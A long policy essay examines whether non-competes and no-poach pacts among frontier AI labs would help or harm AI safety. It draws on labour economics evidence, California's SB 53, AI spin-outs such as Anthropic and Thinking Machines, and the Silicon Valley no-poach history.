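When people quit over safety, the company also loses employees who would object from the inside. Some safety researchers have imagined a careless, rushed company where only ten employees seriously worry about losing control of AI. Those ten might still monitor how the company's models behave in internal use, or collect evidence of danger that would persuade others, as long as the company found their work easier to tolerate than to stop. If ten people can do that much, even one resignation would be a significant loss.

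Others doubt that ten people could do so much. Almost every useful safety measure makes somebody's work harder, if only because the safety team has to keep asking busy colleagues for information. Estimates of the share of the company's computing power the ten might get range from about 0.3% to 3%. The lower figure is based on the assumption that the company gives less to people whose work it values less.

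Even on the optimistic view, a hiring restraint would be a clumsy way to keep critics inside. Many concerned people leave because they find the lab unpleasant or think they can do better research elsewhere. Blocking moves to other labs would keep some of them where they are least useful, while others would leave for a non-profit or a university. Unvested shares also keep people from leaving, but discourage them from saying anything that might lower the share price.

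Hirschman thought loyalty was useful because it leads people to complain before they leave. A lab can encourage staff to complain first by answering complaints in writing, giving critics access to the board, and not punishing them. None of this requires restricting where staff work next. Concerned staff who see that complaints work have less reason to resign.

### How long the leverage will last

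The threat to quit may weaken even without new restraints. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that skilled researchers are so scarce that a lab will want to negotiate if a dozen of the best threaten to walk out. But it also predicts that AI will automate researchers' jobs. If AI could do half of what the departing researchers did, *L* in the first illustration would fall from 100 to 50, and the lab would refuse a request costing 30 even if the researchers were still just as likely to leave.

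Nobody knows when this will happen. One guess in early 2026, not based on any measurement, was that safety research talent would stay scarce for only another 12 to 18 months. Also, only the few people whose judgment still counts might keep the leverage that comes from being able to quit, and their views might be quite unlike those of today's staff.

A stock market listing could strengthen or weaken the threat to quit. Once employees can sell their vested shares, they can more easily afford to leave, which raises *p*. A public walkout could also hurt the share price, which raises *L*. But executives will have to answer to outside shareholders who bought for profit and may punish a delay, which raises *C*. Anthropic's listing should offer some evidence if its staff and managers later disagree about delaying a major release.

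Even if researchers will soon lose their leverage, I think a restraint imposed now would do significant harm, because it would weaken them when their requests might matter most. They can still use their influence to obtain things that last, such as audit rights or laws that bind a lab after it no longer needs the researchers.

### Whether legal protection could replace the threat

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more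 than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Developers may not retaliate against these employees or use a contract to stop their reports, and large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

Unlike the threat to quit, this protection does not depend on whether anyone else wants to hire the researcher, and it can help safety researchers whose departure the lab would barely notice. But it leaves out much of what researchers have fought about.

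- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who works on pretraining, as Coxon did, may not qualify.
- It does not cover telling journalists, the public or an outside group such as METR about the danger.
- It does not reach conduct that is lawful but unwise, such as a political donation, a military contract or a decision to go faster, unless that conduct creates the specific danger the act describes.
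- It protects the person who reports, but it does not oblige the lab to do what she asks.

OpenAI's dismissals show how much the second gap could matter. Much of that dispute was about conversations with outside researchers, whom the act does not list as people to report to. The three also raised concerns with colleagues, and Balesni spoke to a senior executive and a board member. Whether the act protects any of those conversations would depend on what the three said and why OpenAI fired them.

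Labour law could fill some of the gaps. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* points out that American law protects two or more workers who act together over working conditions, even if they have no union. A company cannot legally fire them for organising or for striking over those conditions. Safety complaints sometimes overlap with working conditions such as staffing or whistleblower protection. Workers who strike over anything else can legally be fired, although a lab might still hesitate to fire dozens of researchers at once. The law also excludes supervisors, so it may not cover many of the senior researchers whose threat to quit is strongest.

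Governments can also punish a lab without waiting for its staff to act. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state relied on laws about public nuisance and unfair business practices. But it sued four months after the attack, and to prevent an accident, officials would usually need someone inside the lab to warn them.

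Legal protection can also disappear, because it depends on Congress in a way that researchers' ability to leave does not. According to Wiblin, Anthropic had circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. If Congress passed something similar, California employees could have fewer violations to report, even if the rule against retaliation survived.

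A hiring restraint could exempt people who leave over safety. If researchers only had to say that safety was their reason, however, anyone with a better offer could claim the exemption. If a researcher had to prove it, she might have to reveal confidential facts and wait months for a decision, by which time the lab would have released the model she objected to. A more practical rule would exempt anyone who had filed a safety complaint through a protected channel before receiving a rival's offer. Some people would file complaints just to keep their options open, so investigators would have to pick out the serious ones.

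## Whether restraint would protect today's leading labs from newcomers

A researcher who dislikes how every existing lab behaves can start her own. She will need colleagues who have trained large models, and the leading labs employ most of them. A hiring restraint could therefore entrench today's leading labs against newcomers, even if nobody intended that.

### Why newcomers would lose more

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people know how to train a frontier model, four leading labs employ 200 each, and a new company wants to hire 30. If it recruits evenly from the whole pool, 24 will come from the leading labs. If non-competes make those 24 wait a year, the company starts with six people. An established lab that usually hires 20 people a year from its rivals and loses 20 to them would go without those hires but keep the 20 who would have left, so its headcount would stay the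 same.

Non-competes can also make people reluctant to join a new company. Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara (2014), in *Enforcing Covenants Not to Compete*, point out that people are more willing to join a risky start-up when they expect to find another job easily if it fails. Someone who fears a lawsuit from her old employer may also prefer a large company that can afford to defend her.

A no-poach agreement among the leading labs would work differently because it would not bind newcomers. Researchers who could not move from Google to OpenAI could still join a start-up, which would have fewer rivals bidding for them. The agreement would entrench the leaders mainly if newcomers had to sign it too. Requiring them to sign is also the obvious way to stop displacement, so reducing either entrenchment or displacement would worsen the other.

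### Non-competes and new firms

Most of the evidence on entry concerns non-competes in American states. *Noncompete Covenants* (Samila and Sorenson, 2011) used data on metropolitan areas from 1993 to 2002 to study the effects of growth in the local supply of venture capital. Investors may put money where prospects are already good, so the researchers used endowment returns to isolate changes in supply. Endowments that earn more can put more into venture funds, whatever the prospects of start-ups in a particular city. Extra venture capital produced significantly more new firms, patents and jobs in states that restricted non-competes than in states that enforced them. But these states also differ in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

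Starr and colleagues looked more closely at spin-outs, new companies founded by people who left an existing one. They used employment records from 1990 to 2008 covering about 5.5 million new firms in 30 states, and focused on spin-outs in the same industry as the founders' old employer. They used law firms as a comparison because courts in every state refuse to enforce non-competes against lawyers. They measured how spin-outs differed from other new firms, subtracted the same difference among law firms, and checked how the result varied with how strictly each state enforced non-competes.

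States with stricter enforcement had fewer spin-outs, but those that did start were slightly larger and more likely to survive their early years. For each one-unit rise in the enforcement index, the rate at which spin-outs formed was 0.13 percentage points lower, their initial staff was 1.1% larger, and their chance of surviving the first year was 0.12 points higher. The advantages in growth and survival disappeared after the first few years.

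The likely explanation is that founders with weaker ideas or less money give up, which raises the average among those who remain. Consistent with this, founders in strict states had earned more before they left their employers. Those employers also tended to be smaller, according to Maryland Smith's (2017) summary of the published study. If strict rules mainly deter people from leaving large companies, perhaps because large companies can better afford to sue, the biggest AI labs would get the most protection.

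*The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2018) examines seven state supreme court rulings and one statute that changed how easily employers could enforce non-competes between 2008 and 2014. Studying these changes makes it easier to separate the law's effect from other differences between states. Jeffers followed the careers of 52 million American LinkedIn members and found that stronger enforcement cut departures from knowledge-intensive jobs by 17% relative to the average rate. It also cut the entry of new firms in knowledge-intensive sectors by 17%.

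Existing publicly listed firms that relied heavily on skilled staff invested an extra $8,000 to $10,000 a year for every $100,000 of capital they had. Jeffers estimated that these firms added about $2 million of investment for every new firm that did not start. These figures come from a working paper, but the published article (Jeffers 2024) reports effects in the same directions. If leading labs responded similarly, a restraint would reduce entry and encourage them to buy more computing power, which would help them stay ahead.

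The absence of a single company can matter more than an average suggests. *Born Different* (Baslandze and Vardishvili, 2025) defines spin-outs broadly, as new firms with an inventor who had previously patented elsewhere. Spin-outs made up 28% of American firms that first patented between 1981 and 1999, but produced 53% of the new firms' patents. The most inventive spin-outs came from companies that led their field. A restraint on frontier labs would therefore affect the people most likely to found a serious competitor.

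Baslandze and Vardishvili also compared companies that lost an inventor to a spin-out with companies that lost one to an established firm. Patenting fell by about 8% more in the first group the following year and took about five years to recover. Leading firms therefore have a selfish reason to prevent spin-outs, even if the reason they give is safety.

Some studies find that non-competes have no effect on the entry of new firms in general. Gerald Carlino, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, studied Michigan's accidental change of law in 1985 and found no effect on the rate at which new firms started, according to Today's General Counsel's *Enforcing Noncompetes Creates Startup Jobs, Study Concludes* (2023). One possible reason is that most new firms do not compete with the founder's last employer. Starr and colleagues also found no effect on new firms in general, only on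 spin-outs within an industry. By contrast, EIG, an American policy group, found that Hawaii had 10.2% more technology establishments after it banned non-competes for technology workers, though an establishment can be a new branch of an old company.

The evidence that restraint reduces spin-outs within an industry is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it reduces the number of new firms overall is mixed. An AI lab founded by people from a leading lab is a within-industry spin-out.

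### What free movement gave the AI spin-outs, and what it cost them

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI is in California, so it could not use a non-compete to stop them. An enforceable non-compete would have made them wait or do research that did not compete with OpenAI, and a ban on recruiting former colleagues might have kept the team from forming. Free movement has also helped Anthropic hire from OpenAI since then.

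Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, supported Sam Altman's removal in 2023. After Altman returned, Sutskever resigned over OpenAI's commercial direction and launched Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Verdict reported that the startup raised $1 billion in its first year and was valued at $32 billion by April 2025, although it had released no products. Meta tried to buy the startup and failed. In June 2025, Safe Superintelligence co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta.

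Thinking Machines Lab depended even more on free movement. Mira Murati founded it five months after leaving OpenAI in September 2024, and former colleagues joined her, including John Schulman as chief scientist and Barret Zoph as chief technology officer. The company raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before launching its first product, largely because investors wanted that team. Under a one-year non-compete, Murati could not have started the company until September 2025, after the date when it actually raised this money.

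The same freedom then let larger companies hire away members of the team. Andrew Tulloch moved to Meta, reportedly after Thinking Machines had rejected Meta's bid for the whole company. Zoph and another co-founder, Luke Metz, went to OpenAI in January 2026, and Lilian Weng followed six months later. Verdict observed that even highly valued start-ups struggle to match what Meta can pay. Founders also leave for other reasons. Three of the five former DeepMind employees who founded H Company, a French start-up, left over what they called operational differences.

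A restraint that applied equally to everyone would have made Thinking Machines much harder to found, though it would then have protected the company from losing staff to OpenAI. A one-sided rule could avoid this problem, for example by barring the leading labs from hiring a start-up's staff for two years while leaving their own staff free to join or found one. But people who joined the start-up would lose their best outside offers, so some would refuse to join, and the rule could make it harder for new labs to hire.

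### Whether fewer labs would be safer

A hiring restraint would mostly stop new labs from appearing, and it probably wouldn't reduce the number of labs that matter. Several labs already compete at the frontier, and they could keep racing each other even if it became harder for newcomers to enter. Someone worried about a race might welcome entrenchment because each lab has fewer rivals to fear when there are fewer labs. In Gan's model, adding labs makes each of them race harder.

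Fewer labs could also reach an agreement more easily, and regulators would have fewer to inspect. Going from four labs to eight raises the number of pairs of rivals who must trust each other from six to 28. Taken to its limit, this reasoning favours a single state-backed project. But it assumes that the number of parties prevents an agreement to slow down. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, and it still set no limit on speed. Having fewer labs could also make oversight harder in one respect, because a government that depends on two suppliers will hesitate to shut one down.

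The main argument against entrenchment is that it would leave a few people with great power. If AI does much of a country's work, the people who control the best models could gain unusual influence over its economy and government. A new lab gives customers and officials an alternative. The weakest premise here is that another lab would limit the misuse of power, since it might sell the same capability to whoever asks. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance, OpenAI got a contract. Having a competitor reduced both Anthropic's power over the government and its ability to restrain the government.

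New labs can also pressure older ones to improve. In September 2026 OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising outside evaluators more access, which it might not have done if Anthropic had never existed. This argument holds only if labs compete on safety at least as much as on speed, which is hard to believe when the leading labs have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

Entrenching today's leading labs would also prevent some people from founding new ones over disagreements about safety. Anthropic, whose founders reportedly left OpenAI partly over safeguards, is the best example. But such a lab also adds a competitor to the race, so it makes AI development safer only if its example and research reduce the danger by more than its competition increases it. Nobody can check this for Anthropic without knowing how OpenAI would have behaved if the founders had stayed. Safe Superintelligence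 is even harder to judge because it had released nothing by the time its valuation reached $32 billion.

Research on spin-outs suggests that a restraint would keep out the wrong newcomers. Strict enforcement seems to screen founders by their ideas and resources, and being careful does not help a founder pay lawyers or go a year without income. People like Murati and Sutskever could probably raise enough money to start a lab anyway, though later. A small group that wanted to study safety with modest funding might not. The restraint would then keep out some labs that add little to the race while admitting the ones that add most. This inference rests on evidence from ordinary businesses, and a year's delay may be far more damaging in AI than in most industries.

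On balance, protecting today's leading labs from newcomers looks like a poor way to make AI safer. Having fewer labs would help only if they agreed to slow down or regulators made them, and having fewer labs doesn't ensure either. Meanwhile, the field would immediately start losing new labs and new approaches. If governments did set strict, enforceable limits on speed, the case for keeping the number of labs small would be stronger, because the limits would be easier to enforce.

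### Whether money matters more than talent

A sceptic could say that this argument exaggerates the importance of hiring, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that few newcomers could compete even if every researcher were free to join them. If so, a restraint on hiring would do little extra harm to competition.

But making it harder to hire a team can still matter when money is already hard to raise. Suppose that 5% of would-be founders can raise enough money, 20% can assemble a good team, and the two are independent. Then 1% can do both. Halving the share who can assemble a team would halve the number of new labs, however hard it is to raise the money. The sceptic is right that few labs would be lost, but one of them could have become a leading lab, as Anthropic did.

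Funding also depends on talent. Investors gave Thinking Machines $2 billion before it had a product because of who worked there. If a restraint had kept that team from forming, the company would have raised much less. Samila and Sorenson's results support this, since venture capital helped new firms more where people could move freely. One reason, according to an article by Sorenson and Matthew Marx quoted in Roberto (2016), is that non-competes make it harder for founders to hire their first employees even when they manage to start a company.

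Differences in wealth seem to hurt new labs mostly after they open. Thinking Machines was well funded for a start-up but still lost staff to Meta and OpenAI. A restraint, by contrast, would probably do most of its harm before a new lab opens.

### Buying the whole team

Restraints on hiring favour the richest labs if they push labs to buy companies instead. A lab barred from hiring a company's researchers one at a time may still be able to buy the company, which economists call an acquihire when the buyer mainly wants the staff. A lab that wanted a single researcher from Thinking Machines could make her an offer, but it would have needed $12 billion to buy the company at its 2025 valuation.

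Labs may also buy teams just to keep them from competitors. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) models two rival firms and a start-up that competes with neither. Each firm privately knows whether the start-up's team would be a good or bad fit for it. One firm gets the first chance to buy, and if the start-up rejects its offer, the other firm can bid.

In an illustration with invented numbers, each firm expects a profit of 100 and the start-up expects 10. Buying the start-up's team would raise a well-suited firm's profit to 130 and a badly suited firm's to 105, before subtracting the price. If a well-suited rival buys the team, the other firm's profit falls to 80. A badly suited firm that pays 10 for the team earns 95, so it would not buy if it had no rival to worry about. But if there is an even chance that the rival is well suited and will buy the team next, waiting gives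 the firm an average profit of 90. It therefore buys a team it cannot use well, and it and the start-up together earn 105 instead of 110. It would wait if the chance of a well-suited rival were below 25%.

Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. A company can license a hoarded patent to whoever would use it best, but it cannot resell its researchers, so they stay where they are less useful. In the model, firms hoard most when there are few competitors, especially when a dominant firm faces a challenger. They hoard less when they bid at the same time or the start-up can bargain hard. Frontier AI has few competitors, but its leading founders are well known, so a lab can rarely buy their start-ups before its rivals notice. Hoarding may be a greater danger for small, obscure teams.

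Buying a start-up can also weaken the bargaining position of researchers who do not work there. In *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke show that a firm may buy its closest competitor for specialised staff to shut it down, which lets the firm pay such staff less. Hiring restraints would make these purchases more attractive by leaving researchers with fewer other employers to move to.

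Restraints would not necessarily lead to more purchases, however. Tsubuteishi (2025), in *Startup Noncompetes in the Shadow of Acquihiring*, models a large company that can either poach a start-up's employee or buy the start-up, and finds that non-competes can encourage or prevent the purchase, depending on which is more profitable. Meta, for example, hired Gross, one of Safe Superintelligence's founders, after failing to buy the company. If a non-compete had ruled out hiring him, Meta might have raised its bid, but Safe Superintelligence would also have found it easier to refuse, because it would not have risked losing Gross. Tsubuteishi warns that limiting non-competes could sometimes hurt start-ups and strengthen large technology companies, although most of the evidence on entry suggests the opposite.

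Regulators could close the gap by treating the purchase of a team like any other merger. They would have to include deals in which a company hires most of a start-up's staff without buying the start-up, which Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues call "reverse acqui-hires" in *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*. When Microsoft hired staff from the AI start-up Inflection, Britain's competition authority investigated the deal as a merger. But if regulators blocked most purchases to stop the richest labs from buying teams, investors in new labs would have fewer ways to get their money back. Some would not invest, so there could be fewer new labs.

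## What restraint would take from workers, and when that could be justified

A restraint that protects leading labs from newcomers also protects them from having to compete to keep their own staff. Those workers would lose some choice over their work, some pay, and some freedom to leave an employer whose conduct they think is morally wrong.

Pay is the easiest of these losses to compensate for. A lab or a government could pay a researcher roughly what the restraint cost her, although nobody can know exactly what she would have been offered.

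Money only partly compensates workers for losing a choice of work. A year's salary doesn't replace a year of practice in a field that changes every few months, or a place on a particular team. PYMNTS's *A Review of the Economic Evidence on Noncompete Agreements* cites a US Treasury report's warning that non-competes can make people leave their occupation and waste their training, or keep them from employers where they would have developed better.

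Objections of conscience are harder to compensate for. If a researcher comes to believe that her lab's next model could kill many people, paying her more to stay doesn't help, because she objects to taking part. But a hiring restraint makes leaving expensive rather than impossible, and money can reduce that expense. With a year's full pay, she could stop contributing immediately and still cover her mortgage. She still couldn't do the work she trained for at a lab she trusts, and she might not want to live on her old employer's money, especially if she had to promise not to criticise the employer in return.

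### What restraints have done to pay

The best evidence on pacts between employers comes from eight technology and film companies, including Apple and Google, that secretly agreed not to recruit each other's staff. A federal investigation ended the pacts in 2009. Gibson (2021), in *Policy Brief*, compared salaries at these companies with those at others, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco, using workers' reports on the website Glassdoor from 2007 to 2018. The timing of the investigation probably had little to do with pay, so the change in the pay gap afterwards suggests how the pacts had affected salaries.

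Salaries at the eight companies were about 5% lower during the pacts and had caught up by 2012. Stock bonuses were about 40% lower, although far fewer people reported them. Staff also rated their pay and career opportunities lower. Their ratings of senior leaders hardly differed, which fits with most staff not knowing about the pacts.

*Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) revised the estimated salary loss to 5.6%. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the loss at around $28,000 per worker over five years, and at least $3.1 billion in total. The companies settled for $435 million, or about 14 cents for each dollar lost.

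The data begin after the pacts had started, so they can't show whether the two groups of companies paid similarly beforehand. The estimate is too high if Apple and Google would have raised pay faster than Amazon after 2009 anyway, and too low if the pacts also held down pay at Amazon by leaving it fewer rival job offers to match.

The estimate for stock matters more in AI. A hypothetical researcher with a $500,000 salary and $1.5 million a year in shares would lose $25,000 from a 5% cut in salary and $600,000 from a 40% cut in shares. The 40% figure rests on thin data, but looking only at salaries could badly understate her loss.

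Non-competes have lowered pay too. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, measured how earnings changed when American states made the clauses easier or harder to enforce between 1991 and 2014. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of strictness cut average earnings by about 2%. That average covers all workers, most of whom probably hadn't signed a non-compete. They estimate that making the clauses unenforceable nationwide would raise earnings by 3.5% to 13.7%, though this extrapolates beyond the changes in their data.

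They also found that strict enforcement kept workers from benefiting when employers competed for staff. Where enforcement was weak, workers' pay reflected the best job market since they joined their employer, because a good outside offer lets someone move or ask for a raise, whereas under strict enforcement pay stayed tied to conditions when they were hired. Under strict rules, an engineer who joined a lab in 2022 might have gained little from labs' bidding for staff in 2025. Stricter rules also lowered earnings just across the state border, so a restraint on some AI labs could hold down pay at others.

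The evidence on highly paid workers is less consistent. Johnson and colleagues report that Garmaise found executives earned less when non-competes became easier to enforce, while Kini and colleagues found they earned more. Shi's work suggests a possible reason, since managers with non-competes started on higher pay, which then grew more slowly. A researcher who knows about a clause before she signs may be able to negotiate higher pay in return, but someone already in the job when a government or a group of labs imposes a restraint doesn't have that chance.

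For technology workers, the results point more clearly to lower pay. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that earnings rose after Hawaii banned non-competes in the technology sector, according to Johnson and colleagues. Balasubramanian's team also compared technology jobs with other jobs in states that enforce non-competes more or less strictly. According to the University of Michigan's *Locked in*, an early version of the study implied that if California enforced non-competes as Florida does, pay in technology jobs would be 2.5% to 3.5% lower, and people would stay in those jobs about 7.5% longer relative to other jobs. The Hawaiian ban is the better test because states differ in many ways that could affect technology pay, but Hawaii has nothing like San Francisco's cluster of AI labs.

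### Whether people offered millions need protection

It is hard to feel sorry for someone who has to wait a year for a nine-figure offer. Gibson defends well-paid technology workers by pointing out how expensive housing is around San Francisco, where the income limit for low-income housing assistance was $117,400 in 2018. That argument hardly applies to a researcher with millions in shares, for whom losing 5% of her pay would matter much less than it would for a cleaner.

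If restraint lowered a researcher's pay, the money would go to the lab and its shareholders, who have no better claim to it. People who think researchers earn too much could support taxing them instead, which would leave them free to change jobs. Researchers' skills don't fully protect them from employers' power over pay. According to IZA World of Labor's *Employer market power in Silicon Valley*, 88% of the workers affected by Silicon Valley's no-poach pacts had a degree. Many other companies could have used their skills, but the pacts lowered their pay anyway.

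A restraint designed for star employees would also bind people who never get the offers that stars do. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, summarises research by Andrews and Garnero (2025), who found that in rich countries non-competes and similar clauses had spread well beyond highly paid managers and professionals. Employers use them even where courts won't enforce them, to deter people from leaving. The Economic Innovation Group mentions firms that refused to hire a junior worker although they knew her non-compete was probably unenforceable. A junior engineer at an AI lab knows fewer secrets than a senior one and has less money for a lawyer, so a broad restraint could hurt her more and protect less of the lab's secret information.

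Safety researchers would have few places to continue their work while waiting out a restriction on joining a competing lab. Some of that work requires access to a frontier model's internal workings, which only a handful of labs can give them. A year without that access could end a line of research.

Visa holders could lose their right to stay in the country. American rules generally give someone on an H-1B visa up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor or leave. If immigration officials did not count a year of paid waiting between jobs as employment, a worker on that visa would have to go home, where a less careful developer might hire her.

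In Johnson and colleagues' data, strict enforcement also cut the earnings of women and non-white workers by about twice as much as those of white men. One possible reason is that some people find it harder to take a job far away. A researcher can get around a British non-compete by moving from London to San Francisco, but a colleague who has to stay to care for a parent cannot.

High pay makes it easier to act on conscience. Someone with $5 million in the bank can afford to resign, while a colleague with debts and unvested shares may feel that she has to stay. But rich researchers have as strong a claim as poor ones to be free to leave, and it is no more acceptable to pressure them into building something they think could kill people.

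### Consent and occupational freedom

The freedom to change jobs matters for more than income, because people spend much of their lives at work and take years to build skills that few employers can use. It also protects them from a bad boss. Being barred from one firm takes much more of this freedom from a researcher who trains the largest models than from an accountant, because the researcher may have only three or four other firms to choose from, while the accountant has hundreds.

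Defenders of non-competes argue that adults should be able to sell some of their freedom to change jobs. If a clause benefits the employer more than it harms the worker, the employer can pay her enough that both gain. Johnson and colleagues answer that workers often learn about the clause only after starting the job, or never notice it, and that enforceable clauses lower the pay of people who signed nothing. AI researchers with lawyers may be better informed than most workers, but they can't consent on behalf of researchers elsewhere. Employers make no-poach agreements with each other without asking the workers.

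The safety argument does not depend on workers' consent. Governments quarantine people who have done nothing wrong if they may carry a dangerous infection, and a researcher who knows a dangerous method might similarly put others at risk without meaning to. But quarantine applies only to people who may have been exposed, and it ends when they no longer risk infecting others. The patient's employer does not decide when to impose it. It also seems unfair to make the patient pay for everyone else's protection. A restraint justified this way should therefore cover only people with dangerous knowledge, end when that knowledge is no longer dangerous, compensate them fully and leave the decision to someone other than the lab.

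### Limits in other sensitive work

Several professions already accept limits on what people may do after they leave.

| Who | What the rule restricts | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| British permanent secretaries, who run government departments | Starting an outside job | Normally at least 3 months, at most 2 years |
| The most senior British officials | Lobbying the government for a new employer | Normally 2 years |
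| Former US federal employees | Representing others to the government on a specific matter they worked on | For life |
| Former senior US officials | Trying to influence their old agency on someone else's behalf | 1 year |
| US intelligence staff in designated sensitive posts | Security-related work for a foreign government, or for a company it controls or largely funds | 30 months |
| The same intelligence staff | Such work for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria | Permanently |
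| People who held US nuclear clearances | Disclosing classified information | Continues after the clearance ends |

Britain's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, updated in October 2025, are meant to stop officials from doing favours for a future employer or exploiting what they learned in office. Most officials need approval only if the new job overlaps with their past duties, for instance because they saw the commercial secrets of the new employer's competitor. Departments should look for other work for anyone who has to wait before starting a new job, and may pay them if there is none. The limits can be mild in practice. According to the Cabinet Office's *Business appointment rules advice, July to September 2025* (2025), a special adviser who left in June 2025 joined the advisory firm Flint Global on 1 September, with a two-year restriction on lobbying for the firm and its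 clients.

Former American officials can usually join a company immediately if they stay out of certain dealings with the government. The limits described in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Restrictions on Post-Government Employment* mainly concern speaking to the government on someone else's behalf.

The rule for intelligence staff is closer to a hiring restraint because it bars people from certain jobs altogether. Under the U.S. Code, someone who knowingly breaks it can go to prison for up to five years. But an agency head may waive the rule for up to five years at a time after finding that the job would not harm national security. The rule also doesn't stop anyone from working for another American employer unless a foreign government controls or largely funds that employer.

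Nuclear work is an even closer comparison because it also involves dangerous technical knowledge. People who give up a clearance attend a briefing on their continuing duty of secrecy, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *SEC225, Security Termination Briefing & DOE F 472.12, Security Termination Statement* (2023). They also sign the Department of Energy's *DOE F 472.12 Security Termination* (2024), which lists the criminal laws against disclosure. Neither requirement bars them from working for another nuclear employer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the department may even transfer a worker's access to restricted nuclear data when she leaves a private permit holder for a new employer. Separate controls restrict sharing civilian nuclear technology with foreigners. They do not apply to help that American citizens and permanent residents give one another inside the United States,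 according to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*.

Of these rules, only the British waiting period can keep someone out of a purely domestic job altogether, and its purpose is to prevent conflicts of interest. There is better precedent for making AI researchers keep dangerous methods secret, or for limiting their work for foreign governments, than for keeping them out of a rival lab in the same city.

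Nuclear employers handling classified data work under common government security rules, while AI labs set much of their own security. A move between AI labs could therefore take dangerous knowledge to a lab that guards it badly. This difference is a reason to stop people from moving, but it is at least as strong a reason to give the labs common security rules.

### Testing a twelve-month paid bar

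Courts in Germany, Canada and elsewhere use versions of a four-step proportionality test to judge laws that limit rights. The law must have a legitimate aim and help achieve it. There must be no milder measure that would achieve it as well, and the benefit must outweigh the harm. Suppose a law barred anyone who leaves a frontier lab from joining another for twelve months, while their old lab kept paying them.

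A restraint on competition for AI talent has a legitimate aim if its purpose is really to prevent a catastrophe, which is clearly a good enough reason to limit someone's freedom. Holding down pay or protecting a lab's market share would not be a legitimate aim. The details of the restraint would help show which purpose it serves. If it covered recruiters and product managers, or if labs could waive it in exchange for money, safety would be a doubtful explanation.

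Whether the bar is **suitable** depends on disputed facts. It might slow the spread of dangerous methods, but leaks through other channels would reduce that benefit, and displacement or a more intense race could outweigh it. A court might accept a plausible prediction at this step, but someone deciding whether to support the law should want better evidence.

A bar on every departing employee is almost certainly unnecessary, because labs can instead require secrecy, tighten their security and limit who learns a dangerous method. Andrews and Garnero found that adding a non-compete to a confidentiality agreement doesn't necessarily protect trade secrets any better. A narrower restriction is also possible. British rules can require former officials to stay out of particular areas of a new employer's business. Similarly, a researcher could join a new lab but stay off its largest training runs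 for a year, if outside evaluators could check that she did.

The case for barring people from joining a rival lab is stronger for the few with tacit skills they could not help using there. Even for them, supporters of a twelve-month bar would have to justify twelve months rather than three. If a lab's specific results go out of date in six months, the last six months of the bar do nothing to protect those results. Tacit skill lasts longer, but the worker would still have most of it after a year, so the bar would only delay its spread.

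High stakes can't justify the bar unless there is good reason to think that it would reduce the risk at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster would kill a billion people and that the bar lowered its probability by one in 100,000. That would save 10,000 lives on average, which is surely worth a paid year of waiting for 500 researchers. But if the bar raised the probability by the same amount, 10,000 more people would die on average, and the researchers would still lose their freedom for that year.

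How much a paid restraint harms a worker depends on whether the pay covers shares as well as salary. A researcher with a $500,000 salary and $1.5 million a year in shares would lose three quarters of her income if her old lab paid only the salary. To compensate her fully, the old lab would also have to cover the shares, including any award the new lab had offered to replace those she gave up by leaving.

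The bar would have a better chance of passing all four steps if it covered only the few dozen people who know a particular dangerous method, and ended once other labs could get that method anyway. A public official would choose whom it covered and hear appeals. While barred, researchers would need to be free to criticise their old lab and warn regulators. They should also be able to do safety work elsewhere, unless that work would use the method.

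## Whether a voluntary hiring pact among rival labs could hold

Labs could restrain hiring without a law by promising not to recruit each other's staff. Apple, Google and other companies made such pacts in the 2000s, and the pacts lowered pay. The companies were motivated by business rather than safety, but their pacts lasted for years even though they competed fiercely.

The details became public after employees sued. Judge Lucy Koh described much of the evidence in *In re High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation* (2013), when she let technical staff at seven companies sue as a group. The companies settled before trial, so no jury decided whether they had conspired.

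### How the Silicon Valley pacts began

In the mid-1980s George Lucas sold the computer division of his film company, Lucasfilm, to Steve Jobs, who renamed it Pixar. Lucas thought Lucasfilm's profit margins were too thin for a bidding war over staff, and Pixar's president agreed that neither company would cold-call the other's employees, meaning approach people who had not applied for a job. If an employee did apply, the other company would notify her employer when it made an offer, and it would not raise the offer if her employer tried to keep her.

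Jobs later spread the arrangement to Apple and its competitors. In February 2005 Google tried to recruit from Apple's Safari browser team, and Jobs told Google co-founder Sergey Brin that hiring even one of them meant war. Google chief executive Eric Schmidt stopped the recruiting, and Apple put Google on its own "hands-off" list.

In May 2005 Steve Jobs complained to Bruce Chizen, the chief executive of Adobe, that Adobe was recruiting Apple's employees. Chizen suggested that a no-recruiting agreement between the two companies cover only senior staff. Jobs replied that Apple's recruiters would then be free to approach everyone else at Adobe, and Chizen immediately agreed to cover all employees.

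| Companies | Earliest date in the evidence | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lucasfilm and Pixar | Mid-1980s | No cold calls, notice of offers, no improved offers |
| Apple and Pixar | 2004 | Pixar asked Jobs before making offers to Apple staff; a mutual ban on soliciting followed in April 2007 |
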